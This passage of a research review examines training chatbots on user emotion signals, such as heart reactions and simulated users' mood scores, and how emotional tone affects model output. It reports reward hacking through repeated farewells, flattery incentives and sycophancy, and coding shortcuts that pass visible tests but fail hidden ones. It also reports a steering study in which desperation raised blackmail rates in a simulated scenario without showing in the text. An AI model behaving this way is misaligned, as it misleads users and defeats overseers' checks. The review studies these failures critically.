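Hearts also come from separate conversations, so the training data doesn't include two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. To test whether this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' preference pairs, kept only one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy at choosing the preferred answer was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs. But the annotators had compared both answers before labeling them. Users give hearts without making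 such a comparison, so hearts are probably noisier.

On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would score a random response with a heart above a random one without 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the situations in which users send hearts, because the model sees the whole conversation. For example, a user who has just thanked the chatbot may send a heart whatever it answers.

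Another test removed this difficulty by giving ten versions of the chatbot the same 10,000 prompts. Meta had already compared these versions in live tests. Han and colleagues used the heart model to score the responses, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in the live tests, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Before releasing a new version, Meta could thus predict fairly well whether it would get more hearts.

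However, none of those ten versions had been trained to raise the heart model's score. A chatbot trained on the score can learn to give responses that the heart model overrates, which may weaken the correlation. In the later experiment, the score rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained versions, while the live heart rate rose by 9.7% and 28%. The version with the larger increase in score still had the larger increase in live heart rate.

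The heart model was also poor at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. Users sent hearts for factual answers only when they believed the answers were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model would probably be useful only for improving tone or style. The model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers used a separate safety reward to counteract it.

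### Training and the live test

The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt it wrote four responses, a reward model picked the best, and training made that response more probable. Training also included a KL penalty. Two standard reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

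Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least one million prompts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

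The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts, while the heart rates come from the live test.

The 28% increase means that 128 of every 100,000 messages got a heart, instead of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the moderate version runs from just under 1% to 19%. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to a version, and a few users can send many hearts. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the moderate version's gain might be due to chance.

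Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. But the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, and these are 0.07 and 0.25. For a typical prompt, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it occurred while the chatbot was still being rewarded for helpfulness.

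The trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their responses stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. A warm tone matters most to users in these areas, so part of the increase may reflect a real improvement. But the test measured only whether people sent hearts, and Han and colleagues did not report whether users of the trained versions were better off or more likely to return.

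### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the aggressive version answered several turns of gibberish with repeated farewells.

This happened because users often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Users were reacting to the whole conversation, but the heart was attached to the farewell, so the reward model learned to predict that users would like farewells. This is a credit assignment error, even though an emoji seems to show exactly which message the user is reacting to.

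Follow-up questions lowered heart scores for a related reason. Users are invited to type an answer to a question, but are free to send a heart after a kind closing statement. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline response ended by asking what was on their mind. A response with a higher heart score replaced that question with encouragement and an offer of resources.

The training setup did little to prevent this. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so when the heart model picked the best of four responses, their helpfulness didn't count. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response already scores well on helpfulness.

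The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat its farewells. But the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as before and asked half as many follow-up questions, so it had learned the same habit to a lesser degree.

Messages containing "bye" probably explain little of the increase in hearts directly. If the extra ones drew hearts at twice the average rate, the rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase the overall heart rate by only about 2%. The warmer tone and farewells that used other words probably contributed more.

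Shorter conversations could also have raised the rate, even if users were no more pleased. For example, if a user sends one heart at the end of every conversation and the chatbot's messages per conversation fall from ten to eight, hearts per message rise by 25%. Han and colleagues did not report conversation lengths, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

Earlier chatbots had the opposite fault. Jaques and colleagues rewarded their bot for asking questions, and it asked too many. BlenderBot became provocative when Pang and colleagues chose messages likely to get a reply. Rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking can therefore push it in the opposite direction from rewarding it for hearts, and neither reward measures whether users got what they wanted.

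### Feedback in follow-up messages

Most users never send a heart reaction, but many tell the chatbot what was wrong with its last answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased requests, pointed out or corrected mistakes, or asked for missing information.

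Such messages can be calm, so feedback and emotion only partly overlap. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses the sentiment of software developers' prompts to estimate their satisfaction. Negative conversations lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. A reward for long conversations would therefore have favoured negative ones. The paper proposes using sentiment to find conversations worth examining and to select training data. A misread message would then waste a reviewer's time but wouldn't go directly into a reward.

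Liu and colleagues found that feedback is hard to detect automatically. They asked GPT-4o-mini to label each message as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. It was right 55% of the time and found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Newer models may do better. Liu and colleagues also found that users often praised a chatbot for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing, and some did so to encourage further harmful answers. Even with better detection, training on praise would reward the chatbot for answering such requests.

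Liu and colleagues then tested several ways of training on feedback. Simply encouraging responses that users had praised and discouraging those they had criticised gave mixed results. Vicuna-7B's score on WildBench, a benchmark of complex requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3, while another model's score improved.

The researchers also used the content of the criticism. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised responses, either using the user's complaint or from the original prompt alone, and trained Vicuna on the results. With one set of conversations, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 on short questions when the rewrites used the complaints and 6.38 when they didn't, but its WildBench score was lower, at 23.4 compared with 28.0. This is possibly because WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned from complaints to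 guess unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is effective. They asked two models to revise criticised responses with and without seeing the user's feedback. In real conversations, seeing the feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

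They blame the poor results of earlier studies partly on evaluation by AI judges. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Liu and colleagues also used AI judges, so their benchmarks may have missed some improvements.

The results on real conversations have two weaknesses. A revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's feedback, but only one of the two revisions was made with access to that feedback, so it could be expected to do better. The automatic check for success also agreed only weakly with human annotators on these conversations (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

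Don-Yehiya and colleagues have stronger evidence from responses in which they inserted errors. The check agreed well with humans on these responses (0.81), and feedback raised the share of corrected errors from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. But the feedback came from a language model that had full information about the error, which real users rarely have. Neither experiment trained a chatbot on the feedback.

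In one study, only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations applied to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the chatbot can use the complaint to help that person, but it shouldn't start giving everyone vegan pasta recipes. A system that only recorded the user's annoyance would treat this complaint like one about a factual error.

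### Learning from what the user wrote

Instead of turning a follow-up message into a score, a developer can let the language model interpret it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how probable the model finds each word of a response before and after it has seen the user's next message. The training signal for a word is

A = log [P(word given the conversation and the next message) / P(word given the conversation)]

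Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the chatbot adds an explanation, and the user complains. The model originally gave the first word of the explanation a probability of 0.5. When the complaint is included in its context, it gives that word 0.1, so A = log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and training makes the word less probable. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, A is +0.41, and training makes it more probable. The method needs no sentiment classifier or reward model, and it assigns credit to single words, whereas a heart reaction applies to the whole message.

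Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Most of the gains were small. Qwen3-8B, for example, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a knowledge test. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% in comparisons by an AI judge, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard questions, mainly in mathematics and coding.

The method reduces the influence of feelings that have nothing to do with the response. A message about the death of a user's dog, for example, is unlikely to change the model's earlier answer about train times. The method doesn't protect against users who are wrong. If a user insists that a correct answer is false and the model would change its answer in response, training will make the correct answer less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises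 a hidden reward representing what the user wants, which may include being agreed with.

### Tone of voice

Voice assistants could in principle learn from how users sound as well as what they say. Hume AI's product page *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice interface that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The page gives no method or results, so readers can't judge whether the product learned from tone or how well this worked. A later Hume AI page, *Empathic Voice Interface*, describes an assistant that responds to emotions in real time but doesn't mention learning from them, so emotion may be an input to the system rather than a reward.

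General voice models may also miss the reactions that matter most for such a reward, such as mild frustration. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models that process speech directly. Seven recognised strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in the voice unless the words also expressed it. In the two models whose internal activity the researchers could examine, traces of the frustrated tone were present but faded before the model answered. The test used synthetic English voices, and real speakers may sound different. Still, a reward based on these models' reports would mostly reflect the user's words and treat a politely worded but irritated reply as neutral.

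## Training chatbots on the emotions of simulated users

Training on real users' reactions is slow, because most users never react and each conversation happens only once. Some developers therefore use a user simulator, which is a language model playing the user. It reacts to every reply, and developers can restart a conversation from the same point to compare different replies. Simulation also avoids exposing real people who come for emotional support to the failures of an untrained system. In the main experiment below, the untrained chatbot left 76% of its simulated users with a mood score under 10 out of 100.

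### How the SAGE simulator works

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a simulator that Tencent researchers built to test chatbots and later used to train them. Each simulated user has a persona (such as age, occupation and way of speaking), a background of events that led to the conversation, a goal such as having a heart-to-heart talk, and a hidden intention. The hidden intention is what the user really wants, such as praise for something they did or a critical analysis of what went wrong. The simulator may hint at this intention but must not state it. A language model writes the background, including rules about which kinds of reply would raise or lower the user's mood.

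After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator answers a fixed series of questions about what the chatbot meant, whether this fits the hidden intention, and what the person thinks and feels. It then produces a number between −10 and +10, which the software adds to an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100. The simulator writes the person's next message to match the new score. At 100 the person says thank you and goodbye, and at very low scores they leave. The instructions define the score as a mixture of mood and engagement, so it doesn't measure valence alone.

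Suppose a simulated user starts with an emotion score of 50. She spent a weekend finishing a colleague's report, and their manager thanked only the colleague. Her hidden intention is to receive sincere praise. The chatbot first advises her to speak to the manager, which is sensible but not what she wanted, and the score falls by 6 to 44. It then says that this must be frustrating, and the score rises by 3 to 47. When it tells her that few people could have finished the report in two days, the score rises by 9 to 56. Finally, it asks how she managed it, and the score rises by 8 to end at 64.

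If her hidden intention had been to get practical advice, the first reply might have raised the score instead. So the chatbot has to work out what each user wants.

### RLVER: the final score as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used SAGE to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They wrote 500 training scenarios and let each conversation run for up to ten turns, or until the emotion score fell to 0. The reward for the whole conversation was

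reward = final emotion score / 100

so the conversation about the report would earn 0.64.

The researchers compared two training algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses a second model to estimate the expected reward, reinforces replies that do better than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) needs no second model because it compares each conversation with the average of a group from the same scenario, in this case four. They also trained each version with and without a "thinking" step, in which the model plans its reply in private notes.

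They tested the results on 100 new support scenarios, on casual chat with simulated users, and on standard benchmarks:

| Version | Emotional support | Casual chat | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
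| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

For the best version, the share of support conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Its support score was almost as high as that of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model that scored 79.9. But the skill carried over only partly to casual chat, where the trained model scored 62.1 and GPT-4o scored 80.9.

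Scores on mathematics, code and instruction following changed by less than two points in this version. But these benchmarks don't include upset users with false beliefs, and training for warmth seems most likely to reduce accuracy with those users.

The trained model praised users more and, with PPO and thinking, expressed deep empathy about eight times as often. It still rarely gave advice, but its advice now tended to raise the emotion score instead of lowering it, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned when to advise. They also found that higher scores did not simply come from longer replies, which they present as evidence against reward hacking. However, a model could also exploit such a reward in other ways, possibly including praise.

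How much reward the chatbot gets for flattery depends on the hidden intentions that the researchers chose for the simulated users. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, users believe they did nothing wrong and want the chatbot to agree, so it is rewarded for agreeing whether or not the user was at fault. In another 132 scenarios, users want a critical analysis of the problem or help reflecting on their own part in it, so the chatbot can also be rewarded for honest criticism.

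### Whether the reward is "verifiable"

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable". The term comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer against a known solution. Wang and colleagues apply it to emotion scores because the simulator follows fixed reasoning steps to derive each change in score from the persona, the conversation and the person's goals. A reader can also inspect the reasons for a score in the simulator's written thoughts, which a standard reward model doesn't provide. Wang and colleagues argue that this openness and the wide variety of simulated users make reward hacking less likely.

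However, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, still produces the score. A reader can check whether the stated reasons fit the persona, and fixed steps may make the scores more repeatable, but there is no correct value to compare them with because the person doesn't exist. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because it has no single right reply.

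DeepSeek-V3 was also the default simulator in training and evaluation. The score of 79.2 therefore measures how well the chatbot learned to please DeepSeek-V3's simulated users in new scenarios, not whether it would make real people feel better.

Wang and colleagues tested the chatbot on stricter simulated users, who hid their intentions more carefully and responded well to 33% of support strategies, compared with 52% for the ordinary simulated users. The best chatbot's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. The ordinary users sometimes responded well to general encouragement that missed what they wanted, which may account for part of the original score.

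Training with the stricter users did not help. A chatbot trained with them scored 44.7 with strict users and 66.4 with ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that strict users gave a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from.

The evidence for the simulator's realism comes mostly from the original SAGE study. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between emotion scores and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that measures the quality of relationships, particularly in counselling. They also report a correlation of 0.79 between emotion scores and ratings of empathy in the dialogue. But DeepSeek-V3, rather than real clients, filled in the questionnaire, based on the simulated users' inner thoughts, which it had also written. It rated the dialogues as well. The correlations therefore show mainly that the model's judgements are consistent with each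 other.

A check with human annotators is better evidence. Four people read 100 moments from conversations and judged whether the user's emotion score should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, and with each other 78.5% of the time. However, the annotators received the same information as the simulator, which normally includes the rules about what raises or lowers the person's mood, so they may partly have been checking whether the simulator followed its instructions. They also judged only the direction of each change, whereas the reward depends on its size.

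Zhang and colleagues also ranked ten chatbots using four different models as the simulator. The correlations between rankings were 0.84 to 0.94, so the results did not depend heavily on DeepSeek-V3. But the researchers had not trained any of these chatbots to please a simulator, so this check has the same limit as Meta's test of its heart model.

### Scoring a reply against its alternatives

A final emotion score depends on how easy the user was to please as well as on the replies. The relative scoring in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* avoids this for single replies. Its system, LUSTER, helps users find things like restaurants, hotels and trains. LUSTER writes six replies at each point in a training conversation, and the reward for each one depends on its emotion score of +1, 0 or −1:

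emotion advantage = (score − average score of the six) / standard deviation of the six

The same neutral reaction can then have opposite effects on training:

| Situation | Reactions to the six replies | Absolute score | Emotion advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful user | Five positive | +1 | +0.45 |
| | One neutral | 0 | −2.24 |
| Angry user | One neutral | 0 | +2.24 |
| | Five negative | −1 | −0.45 |

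In the simplest form of training, each reply's contribution to the gradient is its score multiplied by the direction that makes the reply more probable. With absolute scores, the neutral reply contributes nothing in either situation, while the cheerful user's five positive reactions all push the policy towards the replies it happened to try. Relative scores strongly discourage the one reply that failed to please the cheerful user and strongly encourage the one that calmed the angry user.

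Over many samples, subtracting the average mainly removes noise and leaves the overall direction of the update unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to situations in which the replies' scores hardly differ, which can amplify the simulator's mistakes. If six replies should all score the same but the simulator misreads one, that reply gets a normalized score of 2.24 or −2.24. LUSTER's simulator has an average F1 score of only 52.1 out of 100 for predicting emotions, although telling positive from negative should be easier than telling all seven of its emotion categories apart.

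*MICA* (2026) compares the user's state after a reply with the state before it. It represents the user's unmet emotional needs as a point in three dimensions and rewards replies that bring the point closer to zero. A reply that reduces the distance from 8 to 6 earns 2 points, while one that increases it from 2 to 3 loses 1. A score based only on the final distance would favour the second reply, even though it made the user's state worse.

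LUSTER's designers also trained it on task success, and tested the rewards separately in 3,000 simulated conversations per version:

| Training | Task success | Average user sentiment | Missing or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human dialogues | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| With emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| With success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| With both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

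The emotion reward alone improved simulated users' sentiment but reduced the number of tasks the system completed. Adding the success reward reversed this loss but removed most of the gain in sentiment. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another language model, however, the emotion reward alone raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%.

Paid online workers then used LUSTER and a simpler version to complete assigned tasks. They rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5 for LUSTER and 4.05 for the simpler version, and reported success in 91% and 88% of conversations, respectively. The paper does not mark either difference as statistically significant, and each version received only about 100 ratings. The simpler version had no emotion labels or reinforcement learning, so even a clear difference would not isolate the emotion reward's effect.

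LUSTER ended 22% of conversations warmly, compared with 10% for the simpler version. It also asked more clarifying questions, some of them unnecessary. After one user had received the information and said thanks, it asked what day they wanted to travel. The workers wrote much shorter requests than the simulator did, so LUSTER's training conversations differed from real ones in more than their emotions.

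### Rewarding empathy judged from the text

Some developers reward replies that a model judges empathetic, instead of predicting how the user would feel. *Echo-N1* (2025) trains a judge that first infers the user's needs from the recent conversation and then decides whether the reply's approach fits them. The judge does not rely on what users say they prefer, because this can differ from what they need at that moment.

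Other developers give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and turn the judge's verdicts into a reward. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* criticises rubrics that stay the same throughout a conversation. A user may first need reassurance, then understanding and finally practical advice, so a good reply at the start can be a poor one later.

With a rubric, designers can state their standards openly and include things a pleased user might overlook, such as whether the advice is sound. However, a judge that reads only the reply doesn't measure its effect on the user, so phrases that sound empathetic could earn reward even if they would irritate the user.

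### Tests with other simulators and with people

The most thorough of the later studies is *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Nanjing University and Alibaba. It contains 2,222 scenarios, with 213 reserved for testing. Depending on the scenario, the chatbot has to comfort a distressed user, refuse a user who pressures it, regain trust after its own mistake, or start a friendly conversation. The simulator tracks the user's negative emotion separately from the user's relationship with the chatbot.

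Each scenario has a starting state worth 0, a realistic good outcome worth 100 and a breakdown worth −100. Going beyond the good outcome earns nothing more, which limits the incentive to make users as happy as possible. When the chatbot has to refuse something, the good outcome is a calmer user who is still willing to talk, not a satisfied one. But the score measures only the simulated user's feelings and relationship with the chatbot, so a chatbot that gives in loses points only if the user reacts badly. All 15 existing models tested scored below 0 on these scenarios.

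Zhu and colleagues extended GRPO to give credit to individual replies. They calculate how much each reply improved the user's state, subtract the average for the conversation and multiply by 15. If three replies improve the state by 0.08, 0.02 and −0.04, the average is 0.02 and the adjustments are +0.9, 0 and −0.9. The adjustments add up to 0, so they shift credit from the third reply to the first without changing the total for the conversation. The smaller of their two models reached an average score of +22.4 with feedback on individual replies and −4.9 without it.

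Unlike the main RLVER evaluation, theirs included a simulator from a different model family:

| Model | Simulator used in training (Qwen3-Max) | Unseen simulator (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −22.4 to +22.4 | −23.7 to +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.4 to +28.7 | +5.8 to +18.9 |

With the unseen simulator, the smaller model kept about 90% of its gain, but the larger one kept only about half. Both models therefore learned something that works on more than one simulator, but part of the gain was specific to Qwen3-Max. Both also improved by about 12 points on SAGE. On general benchmarks, the main change was a drop of 2 to 4 points on competition mathematics.

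Each simulator also ranked its own model higher than the other simulator did. Qwen3-Max came third of the 15 existing models when it simulated the users itself, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second in its own simulation and tenth in Qwen3-Max's. A developer who uses the same model to train and evaluate a chatbot should therefore expect the score to be too high.

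Zhu and colleagues also had people talk to pairs of anonymous chatbots in the same scenarios and choose the one that handled each scenario better. The ranking based on more than 4,000 of these choices correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. This is considerably better evidence than DeepSeek-V3's agreement with itself, but people ranked two Gemini models first and second, while Qwen3-Max ranked them fourth and eighth. In the conversations the researchers examined, Gemini often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which seemed to help it more in people's rankings than in the simulators'.

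The participants were acting out assigned scenarios, so their choices don't show how someone in real distress would respond. Their ranking also covers only the 15 existing models, not the two the researchers trained on a simulated user's emotions.

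## How a user's emotional tone changes a language model's work

A language model computes each reply from the whole conversation so far, so a user's insult or plea can change the replies that follow, as any other text can. Unlike training on users' follow-up messages, emotional wording in a conversation does not change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

*Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, an early method that added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to requests to try to get better answers. Researchers have since tested tones from flattery to threats and found none that reliably helps.

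### Polite and rude questions

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no opening sentence. They ran each tone ten times, and accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

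Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, a follow-up with the same main title, repeated the test in February 2026 and added three models. They also used 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and test | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 50 questions (2025) | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
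| ChatGPT-4o, 50 questions (2026) | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 570 questions | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 50 questions | 90.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 570 questions | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 |

In the repeat, ChatGPT-4o still did better with very rude questions than with neutral ones, but very polite questions also beat neutral ones. On the larger set, its accuracy hardly changed across the five tones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, very rude wording raised accuracy by 8 points on the smaller set but lowered it by about 4 points on the larger one.

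More extreme wording had larger effects on some models. When questions opened with threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you", GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 71.2%. Extravagant flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 70.9% to 60.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was most accurate with threats, at 90.7% compared with 89.4% for neutral questions.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared very rude wording with neutral or very polite wording on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The neutral or very polite wording did better in 27 of 36 comparisons, and the very rude wording did better in 5. Only three of these differences were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law and none larger than 3.3 points. The researchers did not correct for the number of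 comparisons, and about two of 36 would reach significance by chance if tone had no effect. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) also found that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

Tone may change how much a model writes, though the direction is unclear. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT-4o answered 570 questions about equally well with polite and rude wording (88.7% and 89.0%), but token counts were about 12% lower with rude wording. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), however, reports that prompts without polite wording lead to longer outputs.

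### Why small tests disagree

The 4-point gap in the first experiment amounts to two questions out of 50. Ten runs make this gap look more certain than it is, because they measure only how much the model's answers to the same 50 questions vary. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in every run, so its other nine runs added almost no information beyond the first.

Suppose a change of tone alters the result on 15% of questions, and is equally likely to turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Tone then has no average effect, but the measured difference will still vary from one set of questions to another, with a standard deviation of

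√(0.15 / number of questions)

This is 5.5 percentage points for 50 questions and 1.6 for 570. A 4-point gap could therefore easily arise by chance with 50 questions but is hard to explain by chance with 570.

The tests also represent each tone by a handful of sentences, so a result may depend on the phrase "poor creature" rather than on rudeness in general. Neutral questions have no opening sentence, so comparing them with the others mixes the effect of tone with the effect of adding any sentence. Yin and colleagues called the model a "scumbag" in the rudest prompt of their 2024 study, which Dobariya and Kumar discuss. In that study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse with very rude prompts, but GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest wording and 75.8% with the politest.

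Rewording a question can lower a model's accuracy more than adding emotion to it. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* includes a test of four models on school mathematics problems. Putting an emotional sentence before the problem lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, while paraphrased versions of the problem lowered it by up to 7.8 points.

### Emotional and distressed users

The main experiment in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* added one-sentence expressions of six emotions to questions from six benchmarks and tested three models. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On medical questions, replacing "I am angry" with "I am extremely angry" made little difference. In a check with one model and 219 questions, human-written sentences had much the same effect as sentences from GPT-4o. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model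 and hurt another.

Distress had a clearer effect when models gave advice. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), six commercial models responded to users who were considering a premature decision. The models' endorsement of the decision averaged 18.6 on the study's scale in neutral conversations and 31.5 when the user was distressed, a highly significant difference. Endorsement averaged 12.2 in a third, "cold" condition, which the researchers used to check for an effect of conversation length, but this was not significantly lower than in the neutral condition. The 324 conversations covered only three scenarios, each repeated six times per model and condition, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other decisions.

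Emotion may have had more influence in the second study because advice has to take the user's situation into account, while a multiple-choice question has the same right answer whatever the user feels. But a premature decision is still unwise when the user is distressed.

### Pressure and shortcuts in coding

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, four coding tasks that were impossible as stated. One was to add up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages, with 20 runs for each message. Its final replies contained signs of a shortcut in 11 of the 20 runs with the "pressure" message, 3 with an urgent message, 2 with a threatening one, and none with a calm or a shaming one.

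But the messages differed in their instructions as well as their tone. The pressure message said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, while the calm one said that nobody could satisfy the constraint honestly. The software also counted the phrases "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests" as signs of a shortcut. Both phrases appeared in the pressure message, so a reply could be counted as showing signs of a shortcut just for repeating the user's words. A stricter measure was whether the code passed every test the model could see but failed hidden ones. This happened in 3 of 20 runs with the pressure message and never with the calm one. Usman concludes that explicit permission to take shortcuts is a stronger trigger than stress.

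### Emotion representations inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic changed the internal activity of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of changing the user's message. Newer Claude models have since overtaken Sonnet 4.5.

They first had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each emotion, and told it never to name the emotion. They then recorded the model's activations on these stories, meaning the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, and calculated

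emotion vector = average activations in that emotion's stories − average activations across all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral conversations. To check that the vectors tracked meaning rather than particular words, they wrote a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain and varied only the dose. The emotion vectors' activity changed with how dangerous the dose was.

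The researchers strengthened an emotion by adding its vector to the model's activations while it worked, and weakened it by subtracting the vector. This is called steering. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as the model's typical activation vector at the same layer.

Researchers tested how steering a model with a desperation vector affected its work on seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to add up 100,000 numbers about five times as fast as Python's built-in function could. The test lists were evenly spaced sequences, so the model could pass by checking a few numbers and applying a formula that would give wrong totals for other lists. Without steering, it took this kind of shortcut in 30% of attempts. The rate rose to 100% with the desperation vector at +0.05 and fell to 0% at −0.05.

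| Vector, all seven tasks | Shortcut rate at −0.1 | Shortcut rate at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperation | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

In one example with added desperation, the model took a shortcut, but its text showed no sign of emotion. A developer monitoring only the text would have missed the cause.

Strengthening the desperation vector also raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated office scenario from 22% to 72%, in an earlier version of the model. Strengthening either happiness or sadness lowered the rate, so the effect does not depend on valence alone. More calm is not always better, because strengthening the calm, happy or loving vector made the model more sycophantic, though weakening them made it harsher.

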